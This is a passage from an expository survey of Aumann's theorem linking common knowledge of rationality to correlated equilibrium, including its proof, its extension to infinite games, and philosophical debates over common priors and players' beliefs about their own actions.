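2. Multiply by p(G), the prior probability of the group. Because p(ω | G) · p(G) = p(ω), this gives Σ p(ω) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω)) − uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0, again summed over G.
3. Add these inequalities for all the groups at which player i plays aᵢ. Since he knows his own action, these groups together contain exactly the states at which he plays aᵢ. The inequality therefore holds for the sum over all those states.
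4. Collect the states at which the others play the same actions a₋ᵢ. The difference in square brackets is the same at all of them, and their probabilities add up to π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The result is

Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, summed over all a₋ᵢ.

This is the incentive constraint, and the argument works for every player, action and alternative. ∎

In the chicken model, Ann yields at the group {B, C}, which has probability 2/3, and there she expects to gain 0.5 by yielding rather than daring. Multiplying the probability by the gain gives 1/3, the same number as in the incentive constraint: 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3.

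Aumann called the result "embarrassingly easy to prove" once one has the formulation. His proof sums over all of a player's groups at once and compares the player's actions with any rule for replacing them with others. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2005), in *Proof of Proposition 3.11*, shorten this further using the fact that the average of the conditional expectations is the overall expectation.

The proof deals with one player at a time, and each player's inequalities involve only his own prior and partition. The common prior ensures that all the inequalities hold for the same distribution π. With different priors, each player's inequalities would hold for a distribution of his own, and the result would be a subjective correlated equilibrium. The proof does not require players to know what the others are doing or to know each other's partitions. As Aumann notes, knowledge of the partitions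 matters only for interpreting the result.

### The converse

Every correlated equilibrium can also arise in this way. Suppose π is a correlated equilibrium. Let the states be the action profiles to which π gives positive probability, and let π be the prior. Each player learns only his own action in the profile and plays it. Player i's group at the profile a consists of the profiles in which he plays aᵢ. If we divide his incentive constraint by π(aᵢ), the probability of this group, we see that aᵢ maximises his expected payoff given the group. So he is Bayes rational at every state, and the players' actions have the distribution π. The three-state model of chicken is this construction applied to the equal-thirds distribution.

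Halpern and Moses (2018) state in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if and only if it is every player's prior over action profiles in some model with common knowledge of rationality.

The converse shows that Aumann's assumptions do not imply Nash equilibrium without some further condition, because they hold in the three-state model, whose distribution is not a product. They also don't select one of chicken's many correlated equilibria.

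### Why rationality at every state is common knowledge

The theorem requires players to be rational at every state, whereas Aumann describes his assumption as common knowledge of rationality. The first condition implies the second, because whatever is true at every state of a model is common knowledge at every state.

The other direction needs more care, because a model may contain states that are irrelevant to the players' reasoning. Suppose the chicken model has a fourth state D, at which both drivers dare and both know it, and each of the four states has probability 1/4. Daring is irrational at D, since it gives a driver 0 and yielding would give 2. The distribution over all four states is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who knew only that he was going to dare would expect 3.5 from daring and 4 from yielding.

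But suppose the true state is B. The test adds C because Ann cannot rule it out, adds A because Bob cannot rule it out, and then stops. Both drivers know that D is false, know that the other knows it, and so on. Their rationality is therefore common knowledge at B, even though they are not both rational at D. Halpern and Moses mention this difference between common knowledge of rationality at one state and rationality at every state.

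When rationality is common knowledge but does not hold at every state, Aumann deletes every state that the test does not collect. This changes nobody's beliefs at the remaining states, because each of a player's groups lies either wholly inside the collected set or wholly outside it. In the example, deleting D raises the probability of each other state from 1/4 to 1/3. This gives the original three-state model, to which the theorem applies. The correlated equilibrium is therefore the prior conditional on the remaining states.

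### The observer's view and the actual choices

The distribution π describes the beliefs of an outside observer who shares the players' prior and has received none of their information. The players also have to reason from this point of view. At state B, Ann knows that the state is not A, but she still has to consider A because Bob thinks it possible, and his decision to yield depends on the chance that she is daring.

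This distribution describes play across all states, so the actions at a single state need not be best replies to each other. At state B both drivers yield and get 6 each. Either driver would have got 7 by daring while the other yielded, so neither action is a best reply and the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. Both drivers were still right to yield, since neither knew that the other would.

Even a crash is compatible with the theorem's assumptions. By the converse, some model with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality produces the worst corner of chicken's polytope, with probability 1/5 on the crash and 2/5 on each outcome in which only one driver yields. A driver who dares in that model thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, and expects 4⅔ whether he dares or yields, so both can dare rationally and crash. The theorem therefore excludes no single outcome in chicken,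 although it does exclude cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What an informed player can expect to earn

Before anyone has information, each driver in the three-state model expects a payoff of 5. Once informed, Ann expects 7 at state A and 4 at states B and C. Aumann and Drèze (2008), in *Rational expectations in games*, studied the payoffs players expect once informed. They call such an expected payoff a rational expectation if it can arise in some model with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality.

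In a two-person zero-sum game, they found that a player's only rational expectation is the value of the game, the amount he can guarantee himself on average. Matching pennies, whose value is 0, shows why. Whatever Ann believes about Bob's coin, her expected payoffs from heads and tails add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. A rational Ann therefore never expects less than 0, and neither does Bob. Averaged over the common prior, their expectations must add up to 0, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so both averages are exactly 0. Since neither player ever expects less than 0, neither can expect more than 0 at any group with positive probability, so Ann must think heads and tails equally likely. Her earlier belief that Bob would show heads with probability 0.6 was consistent with any depth of reasoning about rationality, but adding a common prior rules it out.

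For games in general, Aumann and Drèze proved that a player's rational expectations are the payoffs he can expect after hearing a recommendation in some correlated equilibrium of the "doubled game". This is the original game with each of his actions listed twice. The two copies have the same payoffs, but a mediator can recommend them in different circumstances, so the player can take the same action under two different beliefs. Bach and Perea showed that this possibility is lost when players hear only which action to take.

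In chicken this leaves a wide range. Arieli (2008), in *Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations*, calculates that Ann can rationally expect any payoff from 2 to 7. Arieli proves that the expectations possible after any given recommendation form an interval, so the three Nash equilibria are enough to show this. If Ann hears "yield", she expects 2 in the equilibrium where Bob always dares and 4⅔ in the mixed one. If she hears "dare", she expects 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium and 7 in the one where Bob always yields. The limits of 2 and 7 don't depend on Aumann's assumptions. They would hold for a rational Ann with no opinion about Bob's rationality, because yielding guarantees her at least 2 and no outcome pays her more than 7. In other games the assumptions exclude more. In one of Arieli's examples, a player can rationally expect 0 or anything from 1/2 to 2, but nothing between 0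 and 1/2.

*Weakly rational expectations* (Hellman 2013) shows that these results do not require common knowledge of rationality. Hellman's example is a game of chicken with different payoffs. A driver who yields gives probability 1/4 to the possibility that the other driver is daring irrationally, when her own beliefs about him make yielding the better choice. The drivers therefore do not even have mutual knowledge of rationality. Yet a distribution with probability 1/3 on each of the three outcomes other than a crash fits their beliefs about actions, and both drivers are rational wherever it gives positive probability. This is possible because a driver's best action depends on how likely the other is to dare, whatever her reasons. Hellman proves that beliefs of this looser kind allow exactly the same expected payoffs as a common prior with common knowledge of rationality.

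### Infinite games

Aumann kept his model finite. He thought an infinite version would probably work in much the same way, but he had not worked it out and did not exclude "unexpected difficulties". Infinite games are common in economics, where a firm may be free to set any price. A recommendation to charge one exact price can have probability zero, and the usual formula for conditioning on it would then divide by zero. Mathematicians have a more general way of assigning beliefs to almost all recommendations. But "nobody gains by disobeying" can be defined in two natural ways, and Zoble (2026), in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, shows that the two definitions are not always equivalent.

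Deviation stability means that no player can raise their expected payoff, averaged over all recommendations, by using a rule that replaces recommended actions with others. Aumann's formal definition had this form. *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2008), which extends several descriptions of correlated equilibrium from finite games to continuous ones, calls such a rule a "departure function". Conditional rationality means that, with probability one, the recommended action is a best reply to the player's belief after receiving it.

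Averaging over recommendations shows that conditional rationality always implies deviation stability. In a finite game the reverse also holds. If some recommendations are not best replies, a player can profit by following a rule that replaces each of them with a better action and obeys the rest. In an infinite game, the rule may have to specify actions for infinitely many recommendations. It has an expected payoff only if it is measurable, meaning regular enough to be averaged over. There may be a better action for every recommendation but no measurable rule that selects one for each.

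Whether this can happen depends on how irregular the payoffs are. Zoble proves that the definitions agree for Borel payoff functions, which one can build from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. This class includes practically any payoff function an economist would write down. For a somewhat wider class, the analytically measurable functions, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether the definitions always agree. They agree under one consistent set of additional axioms, but there are counterexamples under another. For a still wider class, the universally measurable functions, Zoble constructs a counterexample using only the standard axioms.

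One of Zoble's games shows how far apart the definitions can be. It relies on an additional axiom, which says that every set belongs to Kurt Gödel's constructible universe. The second player names an infinite sequence x of zeros and ones, and gets 0 whatever happens. The first player also names a sequence and makes one of three bets:

- The full bet pays 0 if her sequence is x and −1 if it isn't.
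- The half bet pays 0 if her sequence is x and −1/2 if it isn't.
- The prize bet pays 1 if her sequence is f(x) and 0 if it isn't. Here f is a function so irregular that any measurable rule for naming f(x) succeeds with probability zero.

A mediator draws x by tossing a fair coin for each digit. He tells the second player to name x, and the first to make the full bet on x. If both obey, the first player gets 0. No measurable rule gives her more than 0 on average, because a rule that did would have to win the prize bet with positive probability. The arrangement is therefore deviation stable, but the full bet is never a best reply. If she has any doubt about x, the half bet on the same sequence is better, and if she is certain of x, she can get 1 by naming f(x). So a rational player would reject every recommendation the mediator can make to her.

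The arrangement fails conditional rationality, the definition that preserves Aumann's result. In Zoble's two-player setting, common belief in rationality takes the place of common knowledge. This means that each player assigns probability one to the other being rational, to the other believing the same of him, and so on. Zoble proves that a joint distribution of actions is conditionally rational if and only if it comes from a common prior that assigns probability one to states where the players are rational and have this common belief. Because this result extends both Aumann's theorem and its converse to infinite games, Zoble takes conditional rationality as the definition of correlated equilibrium.

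## The player's own choice as part of the state of the world

In Savage's theory, a person chooses among acts while uncertain about the state of the world, which her choice does not affect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella assigns a probability to rain, but not to taking the umbrella. Levi (2007) points out in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision problem and a state in another. In chicken, "Ann dares" describes one of Ann's options, but for Bob it is an uncertain fact like the weather. Aumann uses a single list of states for all the players, so Ann's prior assigns probabilities to states that specify her own action. He regarded this as the main innovation of his model, and it has drawn several kinds of objections.

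### Freedom of choice

At state A in the three-state model of chicken, Ann dares. If A is the true state, she seems to have no choice, whereas in ordinary Bayesian theory a person receives information and then does whatever she likes. Aumann replies that the model is written from the viewpoint of an outside observer who does not know what the players want to do. The observer lists the possibilities, and one of them is that Ann dares. Listing it doesn't force her to dare, just as writing in a diary that she drank tea doesn't mean she couldn't have had coffee.

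This answer seems sufficient, and it does not require the observer to be able to predict Ann. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the claim that a free agent's action may be unpredictable even to someone with full information about her and her situation. Even if the claim is true, Aumann's model is unaffected, because his states include the action itself, so nobody has to deduce it from the rest of the description.

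The answer limits what the model can explain. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that the players' beliefs in such models are derived from their actual choices, and so cannot explain why rational players should make those choices. In the chicken model, for example, when Ann yields, she believes Bob is equally likely to dare or yield. Yielding is her best choice given this belief, but the model doesn't show how she formed that belief. Aumann accepted this limit. He compared asking what is determined outside the model and what inside it to asking whether the motion of Uranus or that of Neptune should be taken as given, when what matters is how the two motions are related.

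### Treating one's own action as evidence

A second objection is that Ann seems to infer what Bob will do from her own choice to dare, since the information she conditions on includes her own action. This looks absurd if neither player can influence the other.

Aumann replies that she is conditioning on the information that led her to act. At state A, she can tell from what she learns that Bob will yield, so she dares. The state includes her action mainly because Bob has to estimate what she will do. In Aumann's example of correlation without influence, two players went to the same business school, and a third, who doesn't know what the school teaches, expects them to act alike. Each graduate knows what it teaches, which may help her predict what the other will do, but once she has taken that into account, she learns nothing more from her own choice.

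The reply relies on Ann having some such information. Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, show what can go wrong if she has none. Their players have beliefs about each other's actions and beliefs, but not about their own actions. A common prior is then a joint distribution that agrees with all these beliefs. One of their examples fits matching pennies. Ann and Bob have no private information, and each thinks the other equally likely to show heads or tails. Either coin gives an expected payoff of 0, so both choices are rational. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, the following distribution is a common prior:

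| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1/2 − ε | ε |
| **Ann: tails** | ε | 1/2 − ε |

If ε is 0, the coins always match and Ann always wins. This distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, since the only one in matching pennies gives each cell probability 1/4. Under this prior, once Ann decides to show heads, she becomes certain that Bob will too, although she has learned nothing about him.

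Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi proposed a condition, called action independence, that excludes such priors. It requires a player's beliefs about the others, given her information, to be the same whichever action she takes. Only ε = 1/4 satisfies it here. According to Guarino and Tsakas, Dekel and Siniscalchi showed that common belief in rationality leads to a correlated equilibrium if the common prior meets this condition. Guarino and Tsakas add a test based on bets whose expected payoff to a player doesn't depend on her own action. At least one common prior satisfies action independence exactly when no such bet is acceptable to both players.

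Aumann's model excludes the bad priors differently, by assuming that players know their own actions, which he called a "modest assumption". Bob can therefore distinguish the states in which he shows heads from those in which he shows tails, and he must be rational given his beliefs in each. If ε were 0, then whenever he showed heads he would know that Ann was showing heads too, and he would do better to show tails. The assumption is less modest than it sounds, because without it, players who are rational by their own conjectures can produce a distribution that is not a correlated equilibrium.

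### Should a player have probabilities for her own options?

Spohn and Levi object to a player assigning probabilities to her own choice, because they hold that no one should assign probabilities to options while deciding among them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* names James Joyce and Alan Hájek among the philosophers who disagree.

Levi argues from betting that a person should not have probabilities for her own actions while she deliberates. Suppose that Ann strictly prefers defecting to cooperating, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she defects. She can accept the bet and then defect, so any price below £10 gives her a sure profit. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability of defecting, she must be certain that she will defect. But Levi holds that a person can choose only among actions that she regards as serious possibilities. If Ann is certain that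 she will defect, cooperation is no longer one of her options, and a theory of rational choice has no other option to rule out.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that Ann might doubt whether she would defect after taking the bet, and so might refuse to pay. Levi answered that this changes the example, because "take the bet and defect" is one of her options, and she must believe she can carry out an option if she chooses it.

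Levi seems right about the example, but it may show only that bets are a poor measure of beliefs about one's own actions, since the bettor can make sure of winning. He acknowledges that the argument depends on equating betting rates with probabilities. He and Spohn both claim that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation, but Levi does not think it incoherent to have them.

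Levi believed that his thesis ruled out the common prior and the common knowledge of rationality that Aumann assumes. The theorem requires less than Aumann assumes. In the equal-thirds distribution for chicken, the outcome where both drivers yield has probability 1/3, and so does the outcome where only Ann yields. Ann's incentive constraint for yielding depends only on the ratio of these probabilities, which gives her conjecture about Bob. Multiplying both by the same factor would change the probability that Ann yields, but not her reasons for yielding. That probability matters to Bob, who has to predict what she will do. So the theorem requires probabilities for Ann's actions, but they can be Bob's or an observer's.

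Guarino and Tsakas confirm this, because their players reach a correlated equilibrium without any beliefs about their own actions. For these players, a common prior is a way in which their beliefs about each other fit together, and need not be an opinion that each of them once held. One can still read it as an earlier opinion, since Levi allows people to predict their own actions when they are not deliberating about them. Gul has questioned that reading on other grounds. Common knowledge of rationality causes no greater difficulty, because the proof requires Ann to be rational at every state but never uses her prediction that she will be.

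### Causal and evidential evaluation

To decide whether an action is rational, we have to compare it with what would have happened if the player had acted differently. Aumann's condition makes this comparison by changing only the player's own action and keeping the probabilities and the others' actions fixed. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about, so it makes the same comparison when the action cannot influence what others do. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the player should expect on learning that she had taken it. The two theories disagree when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

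In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, suppose that Ann and Bob think so much alike that they always choose the same action. They both cooperate in one state and both defect in the other, and each state has probability 1/2. Each player knows their own action and therefore the state. When both cooperate, Ann gets 2 but would get 6 if she defected while Bob still cooperated, so she is not Bayes rational. When both defect, she gets 1 and would get 0 by cooperating, so she is Bayes rational. Cooperation therefore fails Aumann's condition even though the players' actions are perfectly correlated. It would fail under any belief about Bob, because defecting gives Ann a higher payoff whatever he does.

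For an evidential reasoner, cooperating indicates that Bob cooperates, so she expects 2, and defecting indicates that he defects, so she expects 1. She therefore prefers to cooperate. This can hold even if the correlation is imperfect. If Bob does the same as Ann with probability r, whichever action she takes, she expects 2r from cooperating and r + 6(1 − r) = 6 − 5r from defecting, so cooperation looks better when r is above 6/7. This calculation doesn't use the probability that Ann cooperates, so Levi's ban on such probabilities would not rule it out.

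Aumann's model as it stands does not allow the evidential comparison. If Ann knows that she is cooperating, defecting has probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. An evidential version therefore has to drop the assumption that players know their own actions. If Ann's group contains both states, she can condition on each action, and only cooperation passes the test. But if the prior gives probability one to mutual defection, she has no other action to condition on, so defection passes by default. An evidential version therefore also needs a rule for actions with probability zero.

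One can also extend the framework to updateless agents, who evaluate a whole plan for responding to information instead of evaluating each action after the information arrives. Suppose that Ann and Bob each learn the other's plan before acting. If both have the plan "cooperate if the other has this same plan, and otherwise defect", they get 2 each. If Ann instead planned always to defect, Bob would learn this and defect, and she would get 1, so conditional cooperation is the better plan. Her cooperation is still irrational by Aumann's condition once she has learned Bob's plan, because she could then get 6 by defecting while he cooperates.

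Evaluating plans does not guarantee cooperation. If Bob is certain to have the always-defect plan, Ann gets 1 from either plan and has no reason to prefer the conditional one. If these are the only two plans, any positive probability that Bob has the conditional plan makes the conditional plan better for Ann. Cooperation thus depends both on the different standard of rationality and on assumptions about which plans players consider possible and how much they learn about them.

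### Frahm's argument against independent choice

Holding the others' actions fixed makes sense only if they would not change in response to the player's own. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, argues that a common prior makes this impossible. His premise is that a state leaves nothing uncertain, so fixing one player's action also fixes the other's response. Applied to state B in the chicken model, where both drivers yield, his argument implies that Ann would yield if and only if Bob did. If Ann dared while Bob still yielded, his yielding would imply that she yielded too, which is a contradiction. Frahm concludes that neither player can change their action unless the other does so too.

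The contradiction arises because both players give positive probability to the same events, as they must if they share a prior. Frahm concludes that players who choose independently cannot have a common prior, or even priors that agree on which events are possible. He finds independent choice easy to justify if the priors are disjoint, meaning that each player gives probability zero to everything the other considers possible. In his example, if two prisoners sit together with a lawyer who will announce their testimonies, each can see what the other chooses, and Frahm expects them to cooperate. If neither can observe the other, he assigns them disjoint priors and expects them to defect.

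The conclusion is hard to accept even in simple cases. Suppose Ann and Bob each set a penny to heads or tails in separate rooms, knowing only their own choice, and the common prior gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. By Frahm's theorem, Ann could not turn over her penny unless Bob also changed his choice, even though nothing in this description connects the two rooms.

I think the mistake is to treat a description of what both players do as a rule for how each would respond.

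At state B, Ann and Bob both yield. Anyone who knows the state can infer one action from the other, but this doesn't imply that Bob would have acted differently if Ann had. Aumann doesn't need another state to evaluate Ann's alternatives, because he takes their payoffs from the game's payoff table, which covers every pair of actions. At state C, for example, Ann's alternative to yielding would result in a crash, which doesn't occur at any state in the model.

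Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, attributes the difficulty to the players' knowledge rather than to the prior. He argues that Aumann's players know each other's rules for turning information into actions, so they would adapt if another player adopted a different rule. He calls a player "cognizant" if she would be right about the other's rule whatever it was. Cognizance is a much stronger assumption than Aumann's model requires. Ann may know that Bob yields at A and B and dares at C, but it doesn't follow that she would have noticed a different rule.

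Frahm is right that Aumann's condition takes independent choice for granted. He reports a similar criticism by Levi from 1997, that Aumann assumes a decision is optimal with the others' decisions held fixed, which may be wrong when the players' decisions depend on each other. But in a game where everyone chooses without observing the others, the rules justify the assumption. The prisoners with the lawyer are playing a different game, since each can make his testimony depend on the other's. Its payoff table would have to include conditional choices such as "deny only if he denies", and Aumann's theorem would then apply to that larger game.

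## The common prior assumption and what is left without it

In Aumann's model all the players have the same prior, an assumption economists also call the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann considered this the only part of the model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, and he defended it separately. Players who share a prior can still disagree, as Ann and Bob did about the face-down card, but only because they have different information. If Ann gives rain a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4, they must have learned different things.

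### Aumann's defence

Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences. Economists accept that utilities differ from person to person, yet they usually give everyone the same probabilities. Aumann's explanation is that utilities express tastes, while probabilities express judgements, which can be better or worse. People ask experts how likely something is, but not what to like. They also criticise wishful thinking, and that criticism would make no sense if all estimates were equally good.

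He added that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but that people who have always had exactly the same information have "no rational basis" for doing so. The assumption is also practical, because an economist studying how private information affects an auction wants any difference between the bidders' beliefs to come from that information. If the bidders also start from different priors, the effects of the information are hard to separate from the effects of the priors.

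As far as Aumann knew, Savage never dealt formally with more than one decision maker. Aumann thought it just possible that Savage would have welcomed the common prior. Aumann suggested adding it to Savage's theory through an axiom. Under this axiom, if rationality is common knowledge, people who dislike risk and have exactly the same information never bet against each other.

### Can rational people start from different priors?

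Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, took up Aumann's question of why economists treat utilities, but not probabilities, as personal. He argued that rational people may start from different priors, which Savage's axioms allow. Suppose Ann and Bob know only that a ball in a bag is red, blue or green. Ann gives red a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 1/2. Neither has violated an axiom, and neither has evidence that the other lacks. They have no rational basis for differing, but also none for settling on the same number. Aumann's argument works only if a given body of evidence permits just one probability, which is much stronger than the claim that some estimates are better than others.

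Experience can reduce such differences. Savage liked to point out that after enough observations all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Ann gives the first possibility a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first possibility and each tail halves them. Once they have seen ten more heads than tails, both put its probability above 0.99. But if Bob had started at zero, he would have stayed there. And when people play a game only once, they may not have enough observations for their beliefs to become similar.

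Morris also objected that a common prior would rule out the public disagreements that apparently rational people have about elections, share prices and much else. Aumann published a theorem in 1976 showing that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", which means that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for rain is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4. The test for common knowledge gives a set of states made up of whole groups of Ann's partition, and in each group she gives rain a probability of 0.7. The common prior must therefore give rain a probability of 0.7 within the set. But the set is also made up of whole groups of Bob's partition, so by the same reasoning the probability must be 0.4, which is a contradiction.

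This objection is suggestive but not decisive, because Ann may suspect that Bob is stubborn or has misread the evidence, and then she can maintain her view without either a different prior or private information. Public disagreement implies that at least one of three assumptions is false, but not which one: a common prior, common knowledge of the exact probabilities, or common knowledge that everyone conditions correctly.

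### Priors without an earlier stage

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised the more basic difficulty that the players' prior may not describe anything. In the card example, it describes what Ann and Bob believed before they received their hints. When two people meet to play chicken, there may have been no such earlier time. Ann has opinions about what Bob will do, about what he thinks she will do, and so on. Game theorists call this a hierarchy of beliefs and can write it down using states and partitions, but Ann may never have lacked the information that the model attributes to her.

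Gul argues that on this reading the prior stage has no meaning, so neither the common prior assumption nor the conclusion of Aumann's theorem can be interpreted. The conclusion depends on the prior stage because the correlated equilibrium is a distribution over what the players might have done, seen from that stage. The alternative reading, which Gul calls "distinctively non-Bayesian", is that the prior stage really took place. It requires Ann to have had beliefs about her own future action, and it gives no reason why her beliefs at that stage should have equalled Bob's.

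Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. Hanson (2006) summarises Aumann's position as the claim that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This makes the common prior part of the definition of "rational". That definition is legitimate, but it requires more than obedience to Savage's axioms, so a critic who accepts only the axioms can reject the theorem's premise.

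Hanson's argument for common priors concerns where priors come from. Suppose Ann is an optimist and Bob a pessimist, and both believe that an accident of birth, unrelated to the matter in dispute, gave each of them their outlook. Ann then has to admit that she could just as easily have had Bob's prior. Hanson requires a person's prior to be consistent with such beliefs, and concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. The requirement seems fair for people who reflect on their own opinions. But the argument replaces the assumption of a common prior with an assumption of agreement about the origins of priors, and Ann and Bob may disagree about those origins.

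### The betting test

Several theorists answered Gul's question about meaning by describing a common prior in terms of the players' present beliefs. In matching pennies, for example, Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. The states are the four combinations of heads and tails, and each player knows which side of their own coin they show. Suppose that, whichever side they show, each gives probability 0.6 to winning. Then both are rational at every state, and each has an expected payoff of 0.2.

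These beliefs have no common prior. Ann assigns probability 0.6 to a match in each of her groups, so any prior that fits her beliefs must also give it 0.6, whereas any prior that fits Bob's must give it 0.4. The game is a bet that both players expect to win, and this is common knowledge because it is true at every state.

A bet specifies a payment to or from each player at every state, with the payments at each state adding up to zero. In a finite model, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which every player expects a positive gain at every state. One direction is easy to prove. If there were both a common prior and such a bet, each player's average gain under the prior would be positive. But the payments add up to zero at every state, so the average gains must too.

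Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a geometric proof of the other half. A player's type at a state is the probability distribution that represents his beliefs there. The priors that fit his beliefs are the weighted averages of his types, and they form a convex set. With the states in the order heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads, tails–tails, and Ann's coin first, Ann's types are (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6). Bob's are (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4). A common prior is a point in both players' sets. If the two sets have no point in common, a flat surface separates them, and its equation gives the payments of the bet. Here the surface consists of the distributions that give a match probability 1/2. Ann's set lies on one side of it and Bob's on the other, and the corresponding bet pays Ann 1 for a match and Bob 1 for a mismatch. Samet extends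 the separation theorem to several sets to cover more than two players.

Morris and Yossi Feinberg had already proved the result for finite models, independently of each other. Feinberg's *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000) covers infinite models that satisfy a condition called compactness, and gives an example showing that the condition is needed. He presents the result as the converse of Aumann's agreement theorem and expresses it using only what people currently know and believe, without a list of states.

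The test must leave out irrelevant states. Suppose the matching-pennies model had a fifth state at which both players knew everything. A prior that gave this state probability one would fit both players' beliefs, although they would still be eager to bet at the other four states. In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) respond to Gul's question with local versions of the assumption, which concern the players' beliefs at a particular state.

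So the assumption has a meaning even if no earlier stage took place, but this does not show that rational people must satisfy it. Ann's and Bob's beliefs in matching pennies are each internally consistent. If they played many times, the coins could not match both 60 per cent and 40 per cent of the time, so at least one player is badly informed. But neither can tell which, and a mistaken belief does not make either player irrational.

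A common prior also restricts beliefs less than it might seem to. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, considers models in which the players' priors differ but treat the same states as possible. For any finite number N, he finds another model that has a common prior and reproduces the players' beliefs about each other up to N levels. In matching pennies one can build such a model from a long list of states that repeats the four pairs of coins in a fixed order:

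heads–heads, tails–heads, tails–tails, heads–tails, heads–heads, and so on.

Let each state be one and a half times as probable as the one before it. Bob cannot tell the first state from the second, Ann cannot tell the second from the third, and they keep alternating in this way. A player who cannot tell two states apart gives the later one probability 0.6, and that player always wins in the later one. So in the middle of the list, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs as before.

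The difference appears at the last state. If that state is heads–tails, Ann knows that the coins differ and irrationally shows heads anyway. Far from the end, both players are certain that they are rational, that the other is certain of this, and so on for many levels, but not for all. So in this game a common prior adds no restriction when certainty of rationality holds for only finitely many levels. It rules out Ann's 0.6 only when combined with common knowledge of rationality, which requires every level.

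Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, judges Aumann's defence of the assumption to be "purely formal" and finds it hard to give the assumption any substantive interpretation. He is concerned with how Aumann's theorem is applied to social norms. The economist Herbert Gintis and others treat a norm as a kind of choreographer that signals to each person what to do, and they use the theorem to argue that rational people will follow it. If the common prior has no justification, the theorem does not support this argument. Hédoin proposes to base the assumption on symmetric reasoning instead, which means roughly that the players draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and expect each other to do so.

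Hédoin's verdict is too harsh if it means that the common prior assumption has no content, because the betting test gives it some. He is right that the test gives nobody a reason to accept the assumption. Symmetric reasoning might give such a reason to people who grew up with the same customs, but this depends on their shared background, and rationality does not require them to reason this way. Hédoin describes his proposal as a step towards a non-Bayesian theory.

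### Joint coherence

Nau and McCardle derive correlated equilibrium without assuming a prior. They start from Bruno de Finetti's argument for subjective probability. A person who accepts a set of bets on which she is certain to lose money is incoherent, and anyone who avoids doing so acts as if she had probabilities. Nau and McCardle apply this argument to a whole group of players.

They imagine an outside observer who bets with the players. If Ann chooses an action, she presumably prefers it to each alternative, so she should accept a gamble that pays her what the action earns minus what an alternative would have earned. The gamble takes effect only if she chooses the action. The observer sets the stake for every such gamble in advance, in sealed envelopes that the players open after they have acted. An outcome of the game is jointly incoherent if the observer can set the stakes to make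 money from the players as a group when it occurs and never lose money on any other outcome.

They illustrate this with a game by Douglas Bernheim. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Ann: middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The observer places a stake of 1 on every switch away from top, bottom, left or right. Suppose the players choose top and left. Ann got 0 and would have got 5 from middle or 7 from bottom, so she pays the observer 12. Bob got 7 and would have got 5 from centre or 0 from right, so the observer pays him 2 + 7 = 9. The observer gains 3 here and at each of the other three corners, and 1 whenever exactly one player chooses the middle or centre action. If both do, no money changes hands. So the only jointly coherent outcome is middle and centre.

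Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The proof uses a standard result about linear inequalities to show that either some set of stakes exploits the outcome or some correlated equilibrium includes it, but not both. The observer has the same role as the challenger in the proof that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.

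This approach has the advantage of mentioning only choices and bets, which an outsider could in principle observe, so Gul's question about the earlier stage does not arise. It also does not require the players to have exact probabilities or to agree on which correlated equilibrium they are playing. In matching pennies all four outcomes are jointly coherent. The beliefs of 0.6 expose the players to a sure joint loss only if they also reveal the odds at which they would bet. The observer could then sell Ann a ticket that pays £1 for a match and Bob one that pays £1 for a mismatch, each for 55p. She would collect £1.10 and pay out exactly £1.

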